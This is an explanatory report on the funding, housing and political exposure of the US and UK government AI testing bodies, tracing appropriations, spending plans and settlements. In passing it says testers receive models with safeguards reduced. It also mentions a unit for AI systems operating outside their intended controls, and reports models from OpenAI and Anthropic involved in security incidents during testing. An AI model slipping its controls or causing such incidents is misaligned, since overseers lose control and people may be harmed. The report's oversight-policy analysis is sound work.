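# Government funding of AI safety and security institutes and their exposure to politics

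## What government AI testing bodies are and how politics can reach them

A government AI testing body is a small public organization that examines advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and tells the government what it found. The United Kingdom founded the first in November 2023, and the United States soon followed. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts similar organizations in ten countries besides the UK, including France and Japan.

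The American body is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement science. It has had three names in three years, so "the US center" refers to it under all of them, and "the UK institute" refers to the British body under both of its names. In each country, the government of the day funds the body, chooses its leaders and sets its tasks. Those governments also want AI companies to invest and grow, and a test result can embarrass a company or a minister.

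### What the bodies do

Most of the work starts with an agreement that lets the testers use a developer's model before launch. The testers try to get dangerous help from the model and report the results to the developer and to officials. The AI Security Institute says it tests leading systems before and after launch, researches safeguards, and informs policymakers in the UK and allied governments. Kanishka Narayan, the minister responsible for AI, told Parliament in April 2026 that the institute's role was to build an evidence base on AI risks to inform government decisions. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces the answer.

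The US center has a wider range of tasks. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its tasks include running unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, assessing foreign AI systems, serving as industry's main contact in government, and resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. By May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can measure what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. Specialists from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

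Neither body can block a release. The US center's task list covers voluntary agreements and voluntary standards, and gives it no power to license or forbid anything. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article published by ABC News, contrasts this with car safety, where a federal agency crash-tests vehicles, publishes the data and prescribes national standards. In Britain, the trade association techUK (2024) explained that the institute meant its evaluations as early warnings, not as rulings that a system is safe or unsafe. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) states that the institute "is not a regulator" and lists the lack of any power to restrict or halt deployment among ten gaps in the British framework. Narayan was therefore making an appeal, not giving an order, when telling developers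 in October 2026 "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system" (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026).

The UK institute also cannot require developers to let it see a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that in September 2026, news broke that the White House had asked leading developers to keep new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute got its access back after 17 days. British law may change. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reported that the government proposed a clause in October that would let it inspect AI companies and test their systems. But Rough (2026), in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing, noted that the government had still not introduced the binding rules for the most powerful models that it promised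 in 2024.

### Names and dates

| Body | Name | From |
|---|---|---|
| US center | US AI Safety Institute | November 2023 |
| US center | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | June 2025 |
| US center | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | October 2026 |
| UK institute | AI Safety Institute | November 2023 |
| UK institute | AI Security Institute (AISI) | February 2025 |

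NIST dates the second American name to June 2025. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The third American name appears on *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), joint guidance with two security agencies published in October 2026. The new British name was in use by February 24, 2025, when it appeared in a ministerial statement (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

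### How the money arrives in the United States

Funding starts with the budget request that the president sends Congress each year. The White House budget office puts it together from the agencies' own bids. It isn't binding, but it shows what the administration wants. For fiscal year 2027 (October 2026 to September 2027), the president requested $854 million for all of NIST. Congress had provided $1,847 million the year before, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026).

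Congress sets up and funds programs through two kinds of law, which different committees write. An authorization sets up a program, states its purpose and may name a sum for it, but provides no money. An appropriation lets an agency spend a stated sum, usually for one fiscal year. If Congress authorizes $50 million for a testing body, the body therefore receives none of it until Congress also appropriates the money. Congress can also appropriate money for an office that no authorization mentions and no law requires to exist, as long as the parent agency's general powers cover the work.

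Appropriations laws seldom specify funding for anything as small as the US center, which gets about $10 million a year. Congress appropriates by account, and the Congressional Research Service lists three for NIST. The account that funds NIST's laboratories and research held $1,249 million in fiscal year 2026. Instructions for dividing an account appear mostly in report language, the committee text that accompanies the appropriation. Agencies usually follow these instructions because the same committees will decide next year's funding. But in *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the Supreme Court held that when Congress appropriates a lump sum without restrictions in the statute, directions in committee reports do not legally bind the agency.

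The last step is the agency's spending plan, in which the department tells the appropriations committees how it will divide the money among its programs. Much of the fiscal year may have passed by then. President Trump signed the fiscal year 2026 act for the Commerce Department on January 23, 2026, almost four months into that fiscal year. Congress can cover such gaps with a stopgap law called a continuing resolution, if it can agree on one.

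### How the money arrives in the United Kingdom

The British process has fewer steps, and fewer people can block the funding. The Treasury runs a spending review, which sets each department's budget for several years. The review of June 2025 fixed day-to-day budgets up to the financial year 2028–29. Ministers and senior officials then divide each department's total among its programs, which is how the UK institute gets its share.

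Each year the government presents estimates, its detailed requests for each department's spending, and the House of Commons votes on them. Members can cut an estimate but not raise one, and a government with a majority does not expect to lose the vote. Members approve spending limits for the whole department and a description of what the money is for. Within those limits, a minister could halve or double the institute's share without asking Parliament again.

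A prime minister can also change which department divides up the budget. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had housed the institute, and gave responsibility for the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department at the center of government. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* announced the move on July 22. Two days later, its press release *AI to power change at the heart of government* placed the institute in the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet instead. The government's page for the AI Security Institute lists it under the Cabinet Office. Multi-year budgets are steadier than annual ones, but the department that held this one lasted little more than three years. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, a comment for the think tank Institute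 for Government, Dunlop warned that such reorganizations can cost hundreds of millions of pounds and leave staff and outside partners uncertain.

The US center therefore always risks a funding delay, even when nobody wants to harm it, because several separate groups have to act before its money arrives. In Britain, a few ministers can change the institute's share quickly, and outsiders may not hear of it until the accounts are published.

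### The four routes of political exposure

Political exposure is how far officeholders can change a testing body's budget, staff, mandate or publications without passing a new law. The definition excludes new laws because a legislature can abolish almost any public body by statute, and counting that power would make every body look equally exposed. Annual appropriations are an awkward case because the money runs out unless Congress passes a new law, so officeholders can cut the budget by doing nothing.

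Someone assessing a body can ask the same thing about each route: who can change this, how fast, and must anyone else agree?

How exposed a testing body's funding is to politics depends on where the amount is written down. If it is in the text of an appropriation, the department cannot simply spend the money on something else. If it is only in report language, a department head can depart from it and face the committee's anger afterwards. If it is only in a department's internal allocation, as in Britain, a minister can change it mid-year. The size of the budget is a poor guide to exposure, because a large budget may be easier to take away than a small one.

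On personnel, the assessor needs to know who appoints the director, who can remove the director and on what grounds, and who runs the body while the post is vacant. The US center's recent record shows how quickly its leadership can change. In April 2026, according to the Associated Press article, its director was out within days of being hired. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also served as acting director since then. An acting director who also runs the parent agency has that agency's other programs and budget to protect, so it matters who fills a vacancy as well as who created it.

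The U.S. Department of Commerce set the US center's second name and task list in a press release, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, and the next secretary can replace them the same way. The task list on NIST's page today is almost word for word the same, with "SI" in place of "AI", so the third name hardly changed the tasks. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that the center also renegotiated its first testing agreements, made with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

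Publication is the hardest of the four to check from outside. The assessor should ask who approves a report before it appears, whether that person can hold it back without giving a reason, and whether anyone outside would know that it existed. Testing bodies have good reasons to withhold some results. According to techUK, the UK institute planned from the start to publish only selected parts, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive or national security information. When results don't appear, an outsider can't tell from that alone whether they were withheld to protect a company's trade secret or because they made a minister uncomfortable. In August 2026 members of Congress began asking why the US center had stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. The center still published other work. Its joint guidance appeared in October, and NIST has since opened a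 draft on evaluation methods for public comment.

Access to models falls outside the four routes because developers grant it. One reason to record it separately is that a foreign government interrupted the UK institute's work for 17 days in 2026 without changing its budget, staff, remit or reports.

### Exposure, interference and influence

A body is exposed to politics if officeholders could interfere with it, and interference means that a particular person has done something that distorted its work for a political end. A body can stay exposed for years under ministers who leave it alone. Laws, budget documents and appointment rules are enough to establish exposure, while a charge of interference needs proof of the act and usually some evidence of the motive. For example, the dismissal of a director within days shows that the post is exposed, but whether it was interference depends on why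 it happened.

Two former officials told the Associated Press, on condition of anonymity, that officials at the US center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that findings "could be altered or muted" to suit the tech industry. If the account is right, the center has become more exposed to politics, because an informal reporting line has no written limits. The article gives no example of an altered finding.

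A testing body can also have independence without influence, or the reverse. It is independent to the extent that it can choose its tests, reach its conclusions and report them without an officeholder's consent. It has influence if officeholders act on what it reports. Moving closer to the center of power can reduce a body's independence and increase its influence. Some people quoted in the same article welcomed the White House connection for that reason, since it might bring the US center more prominence and perhaps more money. The UK institute has long been close to the center of power. In mid-2026 its chief technology officer was also the prime minister's AI adviser, and in November its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote directly to the prime minister in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

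Being in the Cabinet Office, where the institute now sits, does not guarantee influence. Dunlop points out that the Government Digital Service, the unit in charge of modernizing the British state's technology, struggled to bring about change when it was there. A testing body could lose independence by moving there without gaining influence.

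## Tracing the US center's budget

No appropriation so far has contained a line for the US center, so finding its budget means starting from NIST's total and working down through smaller sums. Congress wrote some of these sums into law and others only into report language, but the figure for the center comes from NIST.

### From NIST's total to the center

In fiscal year 2026, the latest year with a full appropriation, Congress gave NIST $1,847.1 million, divided among three accounts. *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a House Science Committee briefing paper for a hearing, explains what each account pays for. One covers buildings and another covers two manufacturing programs, so the center's money must be in the third, Scientific and Technical Research and Services, which received $1,249.2 million.

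Much of the account does not go to NIST's own scientists, because members of Congress reserved $405.3 million of it for projects they had chosen, such as research at a university in their district. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation by two NIST officials, puts the remainder for NIST's laboratories at $843.9 million.

The next sum down, for AI, comes from the joint explanatory statement, the report language that House and Senate negotiators attached to the final act. According to the passages quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, NIST is to spend "no less than $55,000,000" on AI research and measurement science, and "up to $10,000,000" is for expanding that work through the center.

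The amounts NIST actually assigned appear in its next budget request, the *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, which lists $56 million for AI in 2026 and an "existing base of $11 million" for the center. The center therefore gets about a fifth of NIST's AI money and 0.6 percent of the agency's total.

The AI line is easier to find in the 2027 request than in earlier ones, which divided the research account into broad headings such as "Laboratory Programs". The 2027 request divides the account into seven new programs, and AI has its own row under Critical and Emerging Technology Measurement and Standards. Comparing the new request with older ones requires the conversion table in NIST's submission.

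### The figures since 2024

The table gives the amounts in millions of dollars. "Directed projects" are the ones that members of Congress choose.

| Fiscal year | NIST total | Directed projects | NIST laboratories | US center |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, enacted | 1,460 | 303 | 857.2 | up to 10 |
| 2025, enacted | 1,157.0 | 0 | 857.2 | no sum set by Congress |
| 2026, enacted | 1,847.1 | 663.2 | 843.9 | up to 10 (NIST counts 11) |
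| 2027, president's request | 854.0 | 0 | 729.2 | 27 or 28 |
| 2027, House bill | 1,299.8 | 274.6 | 725.4 | no line in the bill |

In 2024, the explanatory statement allowed up to $10 million to set up the center. For 2025, Congress passed a full-year continuing resolution with no new explanatory statement. The Congressional Research Service (2026) attributes that year's reductions to the removal of projects requested by members of Congress. This is consistent with NIST's figures, which show that the laboratories received the same amount as before. NIST counts $51 million for AI in 2025, but the Commerce Department had to decide the center's share without new instructions.

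NIST's total changes a great deal on its way through Congress, as the last two budget rounds show (again in millions of dollars).

| Fiscal year | President's request | House | Senate | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 831.9 | 1,280 | 1,605 | 1,847.1 |
| 2027 | 853.9 | 1,299.8 | 1,100 | not yet |

The 2026 request comes from NIST (2025), the House subcommittee's figure from MeriTalk, and the Senate's from a Senate Appropriations Committee summary. The final sum was higher than either chamber had proposed.

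For 2027, the president asked Congress to raise the center's budget from $11 million to $28 million, according to Gates and Szakal's presentation. NIST's written submission instead adds $16 million to the $11 million base, for a total of $27 million, and the House Science Committee repeats that total. NIST's whole AI line would grow by $17 million, from $56 million to $73 million. That growth includes $0.9 million for inflation and similar costs across all of NIST's AI work, which the presentation seems to count as part of the center's increase. Either figure for the center is usable if its source is named.

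Judging by the published figures, neither chamber's bill names the center in its text. The House Appropriations Committee's *H.R. 8845* (2026) provides $1 billion for the research account as a single sum and mentions neither AI nor the center. Any House directions on dividing that sum would appear in the accompanying committee report, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026).

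The Senate counterpart to that report is the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*. The committee supports AI research at NIST in general terms in the opening pages, alongside quantum science and other fields. Its short summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for all of NIST, with no separate figure for the center. The Senate bill is a draft dated November 12, which staff prepared for the committee to amend (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026).

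Neither committee's version is final. Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, published in November 2026, describes negotiations still under way, with a continuing resolution funding the agencies until December 11. If the two chambers agree on a bill, their negotiators will probably write a new joint statement, as they did for 2026. An assessor should check that statement for the center's funding before relying on either committee's version.

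### "Up to" and "no less than"

The committees asked NIST to spend "no less than $55 million" on AI, but the wording sets no minimum for the center. Giving it $10 million, $2 million or nothing would all be consistent with "up to $10 million", and the choice is the department's.

Even people who follow the subject closely misstate these figures. In a letter to House appropriators in April 2026, a coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, wrote that Congress had provided $55 million for NIST's AI work "with $10 million allocated to" the center. The $10 million was the most the center could receive, not a guaranteed amount. Elsewhere the group wrote that the act allots "up to $55 million" for AI at NIST, when $55 million was the minimum.

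This difference greatly affects the center's political exposure. Under the 2026 statement, an administration that disliked the center could have shrunk it while fully following Congress's directions, as long as NIST spent the $55 million on some kind of AI research. As a general safeguard, the statement bars agencies from cutting any program listed in it, or moving its money elsewhere, without the appropriations committees' prior approval, according to Federal Budget IQ. That helps a program with a fixed sum, but when Congress has set only a ceiling, it's hard to say how much money the safeguard protects, because there is no agreed amount from which to measure a cut.

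### Why NIST counts $11 million

NIST's base for the center is $1 million above the ceiling, and NIST doesn't explain the difference where it states the figure. There are a few possible explanations, which could all be true.

The statement sets aside up to $10 million "to expand on" NIST's AI efforts through the center, but this wording may allow the center to receive more. If the ceiling covers only that expansion, the center can also draw on the rest of NIST's AI money. The figures are consistent with this reading, since NIST's AI line of $56 million is also $1 million above its floor, and the extra million may have gone to the center.

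The ceiling is also only report language, so going slightly over it would break no law. The committees could object, but they are unlikely to fight over $1 million in a year when the administration wants to give the center more.

Finally, the $11 million may have been provisional, because NIST published it in April 2026, before the executive branch had finished reviewing the plan for spending that year's money. It is safest to report $10 million as the most that Congress mentioned and $11 million as the base from which NIST calculated its request.

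### The review of NIST's spending plan

According to the presentation *NIST Budget Update* (Szakal, 2025), NIST drafts a spending plan, the Commerce Department and the White House budget office review it, and Congress approves it before the funds go to NIST.

Agencies had to submit their plans by March 9, 45 days after the 2026 act was signed on January 23. Gates and Szakal's presentation of June 16 still listed NIST's plan as "under Executive Branch review", more than three months after the deadline and with less than four months of the fiscal year remaining.

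The appropriations committees had wanted the plans before deciding on the next year's funding. But the House committee sent its 2027 bill to the full House on May 15, a month before that presentation. If the timeline on the slide is right, the committee proposed NIST's next budget without an approved plan for spending the current one.

Nothing suggests that anyone held up the plan because of the center, which accounts for a tiny part of it. But the delay shows that White House budget officials can slow the division of money Congress has already provided without rejecting a plan or giving a public reason. As a result, a testing body may not know for most of the year how much it can commit to hiring or to a contract for computing power.

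Unspent money can carry over into later years, so a year's appropriation is a poor measure of that year's spending. The research account carried $81 million from 2025 into 2026, and the House's 2027 bill would keep the account available "until expended". NIST's AI line had $51.0 million for 2025, but NIST obligated (legally committed) only $38.2 million. It expected to obligate $70.0 million in 2026, well above that year's $56 million. These amounts cover all of NIST's AI work, so they don't show how much of the carried-over money belonged to the center.

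### Money from the Technology Modernization Fund

The center also received $10 million over two years from the Technology Modernization Fund, which is separate from NIST's own appropriation. Congress created the fund in 2017 to help agencies replace outdated computer systems. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles federal property and purchasing, runs it. Agencies propose projects, and a board of federal technology officials chooses which to fund.

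The award averages $5 million a year, half the $10 million ceiling. Because it was temporary and for a technology project, the center could not count on it for permanent salaries.

Whether the center must repay the $10 million depends on the agreement behind the award. The fund's law normally requires an agency to repay the money under a written agreement, on a schedule of up to five years, and the repayments go to later projects. Since 2021, when Congress added $1 billion to the fund, the board has been willing to accept partial or minimal repayment from some projects. An assessor should therefore ask for the agreement before treating the $10 million as a grant. If NIST owes some of it, the repayments will reduce a later year's budget.

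NIST's research account received $4.3 million from GSA in 2025 "for IT modernization". This could be an installment of the center's award, but the entry names neither the fund nor the center. NIST lists no similar transfer for 2026 or 2027, and no transfers out of the account in any of the three years. That doesn't rule out repayment, because NIST could record a repayment as ordinary spending.

### Common misreadings

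NIST's $55 million for AI covers all of the agency's AI research and measurement. In a presentation on its AI programs, NIST (2026) divided that work between the center and the Information Technology Laboratory, a much older part of the agency that also develops guidelines and standards. The most common mistake is to give the full $55 million as the center's budget, which makes that budget look five times as large as it is.

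NIST's total is just as easy to misread, because it includes $663.2 million for projects that members of Congress directed, money that NIST mostly passes on to others. Of this, $405.3 million was in the research account and $257.9 million in construction. NIST's total rose by 60 percent between 2025 and 2026, and the Senate Commerce Committee's *Science Survives Existential Threat From Trump Budget as Senate Rejects Gutting NASA* presented the $1.847 billion as more than double the president's request. Both comparisons are correct, but they include the money for these projects.

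Excluding the directed projects, NIST's total grew by 2 percent, from $1,157.0 million to $1,183.9 million, and all of that growth went to maintaining and repairing buildings. Funding for the laboratories fell from $857.2 million to $843.9 million.

The research account's total in the House's 2027 bill can mislead in the same way. The bill provides $1,000 million, far above the $729.2 million that the president requested. But $274.6 million of it is for directed projects, and the bill forbids NIST to move that money to any other purpose. The laboratories would get $725.4 million, slightly less than the president requested. A summary by the House Appropriations Committee Democrats correctly excludes directed projects from its comparison and reports a drop of $119 million from 2026. The protection for directed projects shows how Congress can secure funding, but the bill neither sets an amount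 for the center nor forbids NIST to move the center's money elsewhere.

The size of a cut depends on the year used for comparison. MeriTalk described the 2026 request for NIST as a cut of $325 million from 2025, while NIST described the same request as a decrease of about $628 million. NIST's figure is consistent only with a base of about $1,460 million, the 2024 total, which included directed projects that Congress had since removed.

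The House Science Committee's paper contains a smaller confusion, between two sums of $11 million. One is the center's existing base. The other is the part of the requested $16 million increase that would pay for rapid testing of American and foreign AI systems, while the remaining $5 million would pay for research and published evaluations. The committee merged the two sums when it wrote that the increase "includes a base of $11 million". NIST's submission lists the base and the increase separately, for a total of $27 million.

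In June 2026, the House Science Committee approved a bill to authorize the center. The bill specifies $20 million a year for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), but would not itself provide any of that money.

### A larger center in a smaller agency

The president's 2027 request would more than double the center's budget while cutting NIST's total laboratory budget from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. The lower total includes the center's increase, so other work would lose more than the difference between the totals. NIST's laboratory work outside AI would fall 17 percent, from $787.9 million to $656.2 million. These are some of the budget lines involved, in millions of dollars.

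| Program | 2026 | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence, including the center | 56.0 | 73.0 |
| Quantum science | 90.0 | 62.0 |
| Biotechnology | 57.4 | 38.0 |
| Cybersecurity and privacy | 88.0 | 85.0 |
| Fundamental and applied measurement science | 253.1 | 204.5 |

Some of these cuts could hurt the center's own work. Designing a test of whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon requires experts in the underlying science as well as in AI. NIST pays for its biotechnology and cybersecurity specialists through other programs, and biotechnology funding would fall by a third.

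NIST does not plan to remove posts from those programs in 2027. The savings in biotechnology and quantum science would come from contracts, grants, supplies and equipment, so the center could still ask a NIST biologist for advice, but that biologist would have less money for experiments. The laboratories had already shrunk, with posts in the research account falling from 2,675 in 2025 to 2,450 in 2026, even though AI gained 12.

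With more money, the center could hire some of this expertise itself. The request would fund 34 new posts, including two senior specialists in offensive cybersecurity and two physical scientists. None of the posts is titled "biologist", although some of the "research scientist" posts could go to biologists. Other agencies also lend specialists for some tests. The cuts would therefore probably do more damage in biology than in cybersecurity, where the proposed cut is small and the center plans to hire.

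The imbalance also affects the center's position inside NIST. The House bill gives the laboratories almost exactly the total the president wanted, in one undivided sum. If Congress passed that figure and NIST still raised the center to $28 million, the extra $17 million would have to come from the rest of the laboratories' budget. Unless the negotiators set a minimum for the center, the increase would also depend on the officials who write the spending plan, and they or their successors could reverse it the following year.

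## Tracing the UK institute's budget

The UK institute has much more money than the US center. Its budget for 2026–27 started at £60 million (about $80 million), while NIST counted $11 million for the US center. In 2025 the British government presented the institute's new four-year settlement as an investment, although the settlement cut the yearly budget and then froze it. The government has since added money twice and broken up the department that held the budget.

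### From the taskforce to the institute

The institute grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government set up in 2023 with £100 million. That was a start-up sum, not a yearly budget, so it is a poor baseline for judging whether later funding rose or fell. It is also easy to confuse with funding for the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. *Spring Budget puts UK on fast-track to becoming science and technology superpower*, a 2024 government press release, announced £50 million over five years for the Turing, which brought that institute's total to £100 million as well.

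Spending in 2024–25 is harder to trace. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which then housed the institute, recorded no research and development (R&D) spending for it that year. In a memorandum to Parliament, DSIT (2026) explained that the institute "was established at the start of 2025-26", but by then it was more than a year old. DSIT had probably counted the institute's costs under another heading until the institute got its own budget line. The rise in R&D spending shown in the memorandum, from nothing to £69 million in a year, comes from the bookkeeping.

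### The £240 million settlement

Rachel Reeves, then the chancellor (the finance minister), announced the spending review in June 2025. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that she had "pledged £240m" for the institute. According to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, the money was part of £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's program to expand AI use and development. The £2 billion was also to pay for a twentyfold expansion of the country's public computing capacity for AI research, which makes the £240 million look like growth too.

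At the end of October, DSIT (2025) published a table of its R&D plans, which gave the institute £66 million in 2025–26 and £60 million in each of the following four years. The last two columns below show those sums in millions of pounds, adjusted for inflation of 2 percent a year.

| Financial year | Planned budget | Value in 2025–26 prices | Change from 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–26 | 66 | 66.0 | |
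| 2026–27 | 60 | 58.8 | −11% |
| 2027–28 | 60 | 57.7 | −13% |
| 2028–29 | 60 | 56.5 | −14% |
| 2029–30 | 60 | 55.4 | −16% |

In cash terms, the budget falls by 9 percent in the first year and then stays flat. At 2 percent annual inflation, £60 million in 2029–30 would be worth £55.4 million in 2025–26 prices, 16 percent below the starting budget. Keeping up with that inflation would have taken about £277 million over the four years, £37 million more than the £240 million budgeted.

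DSIT introduced the table by writing that its allocations would support "vital investment" in universities, research institutes and businesses. The government counts R&D spending as investment, so the phrase isn't false. But "an investment of £240 million" gives only the total, and a reader needs the previous year's budget to see that the yearly sum fell.

According to Times Higher Education's *Reeves uplifts Aria budget to £1 billion and funds AI courses*, DSIT's budget was to rise from £13.9 billion in 2025–26 to £16.5 billion in 2028–29, or 19 percent in cash. Only two of the nine organizations and programs in DSIT's table were to receive less in 2029–30 than in 2025–26: the institute and the British contribution to European Union research programs, where DSIT expected some costs to wind down.

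By contrast, the budget of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, was to more than double, from £184 million to £400 million, and DSIT promised to look for chances to increase it further. DSIT made no such promise in its footnote on the institute. It wrote that the institute's funding "reflects planned activity to maintain current operations", but did not explain how the institute would maintain them with £6 million less.

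### What the £60 million covers

The footnote doesn't mention computing, grants or salaries, so the table doesn't show how much of the £60 million goes to testing. DSIT warned that the table covered only R&D spending for the Office for Life Sciences, but the institute's footnote has no similar warning. Perhaps all of the institute's spending counts as R&D, or perhaps DSIT paid for some overheads, such as offices, from another budget.

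The institute may also get some of its computing from the AI Research Resource, a national pool of computers for AI research that the spending review funded separately. If the institute uses those machines without paying for them, the £60 million understates what the government provides.

Grant money that passes through the institute does not pay for its own staff. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a £5 million program through which the institute awards outside researchers up to £200,000 per project. If the £5 million came out of a single year's £66 million budget, it would be about 8 percent of the total. Companies and charities also contribute to some of the institute's grant programs. An assessor comparing the institute with the US center should therefore ask for a breakdown into staff, computing and grants before relying on the totals.

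The R&D label also explains why the institute has a figure for 2029–30. DSIT's R&D spending counts as investment, and the spending review's investment budgets run a year longer than its day-to-day ones.

### How firm a multi-year settlement is

A settlement gives the institute's managers a figure to plan with, so they can sign a contract that runs past the end of the financial year with a fair idea of the money available to honor it. Managers at the US center often can't do this. If ministers cut the institute's budget to £40 million, anyone could also compare that with the £60 million planned in the published table.

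The settlement binds the Treasury and DSIT to each other much more than it binds either to the institute. DSIT told readers to treat its figures for individual programs "as a guide", and reserved the right to move money between years, reallocate underspends and "deprioritise investment that is not delivering the outcomes expected". The last of these is the most worrying for a testing body, because ministers decide which outcomes they expect, and a minister who disliked the institute's findings could use that wording to justify a cut.

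The Treasury can prevent some of this by ring-fencing a budget, which means the department needs the Treasury's permission to spend savings from it on anything else. The ring-fences that DSIT listed in February 2026 covered depreciation and financial transactions such as loans and investments, but not the institute. DSIT was still discussing a new set with the Treasury, so the institute could still get one. Even then, the Treasury could agree to relax it. A ring-fence does not fix the budget in law, and the institute has no founding statute that could protect its funding.

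Parliament votes only on DSIT's totals, and the accompanying explanations give little more detail. DSIT describes its spending in large blocks, and AI falls into one called "Support for the Digital, Broadcasting and Media Sectors", together with broadband and two regulators. It generally explains changes to a block that exceed both 10 percent and £10 million. If the institute's money was in that block's £250.5 million investment budget, as seems likely, DSIT could have cut the institute's funding by a third without crossing the threshold.

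The institute's own figure appears further down, in a table that DSIT added because a House of Commons committee asked for it. DSIT noted that the table "does not represent a firm spending commitment".

The same table shows that by February 2026, four of its eleven lines had changed by more than 10 percent from the year's initial allocations. The largest change was to the Office for Life Sciences, whose R&D budget fell from £129 million to £22.3 million. Most of the reasons were routine. Some of that office's money went to the health department and the governments of Scotland and Wales, and the Met Office, the national weather service, received more because a payment for a supercomputer was delayed by a year. None of this looks like political interference, but it shows that a department can move most of a program's budget within a year using ordinary procedures. A minister with political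 motives could use the same procedures.

### What changed in 2026

In February, the institute's own budget line for 2025–26 rose from £66 million to £69.0 million. DSIT gave no reason for the 4.5 percent increase, which was too small to require one. The plan for later years stayed at £60 million a year, so the increase made the coming drop steeper. The budget would now fall by 13 percent in the first year, and after inflation the 2029–30 budget would be worth about 20 percent less than the 2025–26 one.

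The much larger change came in the fall, under a new prime minister and a new chancellor, John Healey. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced "an additional £120 million investment" in the institute on October 24, for testing, research and the development of technical standards. Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026) confirmed four days later that the money was in Healey's first Budget.

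The announcement did not specify the years, so nobody can work out the institute's new annual budget from it. If the government spends all £120 million in the three years from 2027–28, the institute will have an average of £100 million a year. If the sum also covers 2026–27, the average over four years will be £90 million. If it runs past 2029–30, the yearly increase will be smaller. In the first two cases, the four-year total would be £360 million, well above the £277 million needed to keep up with 2 percent inflation, and the planned cut would have become a large increase.

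The institute's funding also shouldn't be combined with the money for several new security projects in the same Budget. Koopman lists £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which is to detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls, and £70 million for a center that looks for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Another £165 million goes to biosecurity. These projects cover subjects close to the institute's own, but the government announced them separately.

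The institute did not lose funding when the prime minister changed, and the first Budget afterwards brought a large increase. It is less clear whether the new government caused the increase. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links it to growing concern about AI safety, after models from OpenAI and Anthropic were involved in security incidents during testing. The previous prime minister might have responded the same way. Burnham and Healey also belong to the party that made the 2025 settlement, so the institute's budget has not been through a change of governing party since then.

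Sixteen months after a review that was supposed to settle budgets for years, the chancellor raised the institute's four-year total by half. The increase is a good sign of the current government's attitude, but it is less reassuring about the security of the institute's funding, because no rule makes it much harder to remove such a sum than to add it.

The figures for later years may change again. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) states that the prime minister and the chancellor will set out their plans in a "10 Year Plan and the next spending review". A new review normally replaces the old one's figures for any years both cover, so the £60 million for 2029–30 is better understood as the government's current intention than as money set aside.

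The institute's move to the Cabinet Office has made its budget harder to trace for now. When the government moved several cybersecurity teams from the Cabinet Office to DSIT in June 2025, their budgets were not transferred until the supplementary estimate, the revised spending request that DSIT explained to Parliament the following February. If the Treasury does the same with the institute, its money will appear in the Cabinet Office's figures in early 2027. The Cabinet Office's explanation of that year's supplementary estimate would be the best place to look for how the £120 million is divided by year, but it may not list the institute separately unless a committee asks.

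## How other governments fund and house their AI testing bodies

Other governments have mostly put their testing bodies inside existing organizations. The choice of host affects a body's political exposure because the host usually receives the money first. The host's leaders may be able to shrink the testing body even when government spending on AI rises.

| Body | Founded | Host | Type of host |
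|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | 2024 | European Commission | Department or equivalent |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Federal innovation department | Department or equivalent |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | November 2025 | Federal industry department | Department or equivalent |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | IPA, an information technology agency | Technical agency |
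| South Korean AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | ETRI, an electronics research institute | Public research institute |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | May 2024 | Nanyang Technological University | University |
| INESIA (France) | February 2025 | Several public bodies | Network |
| IndiaAI Safety Institute | January 2025 | Several research organizations | Network |

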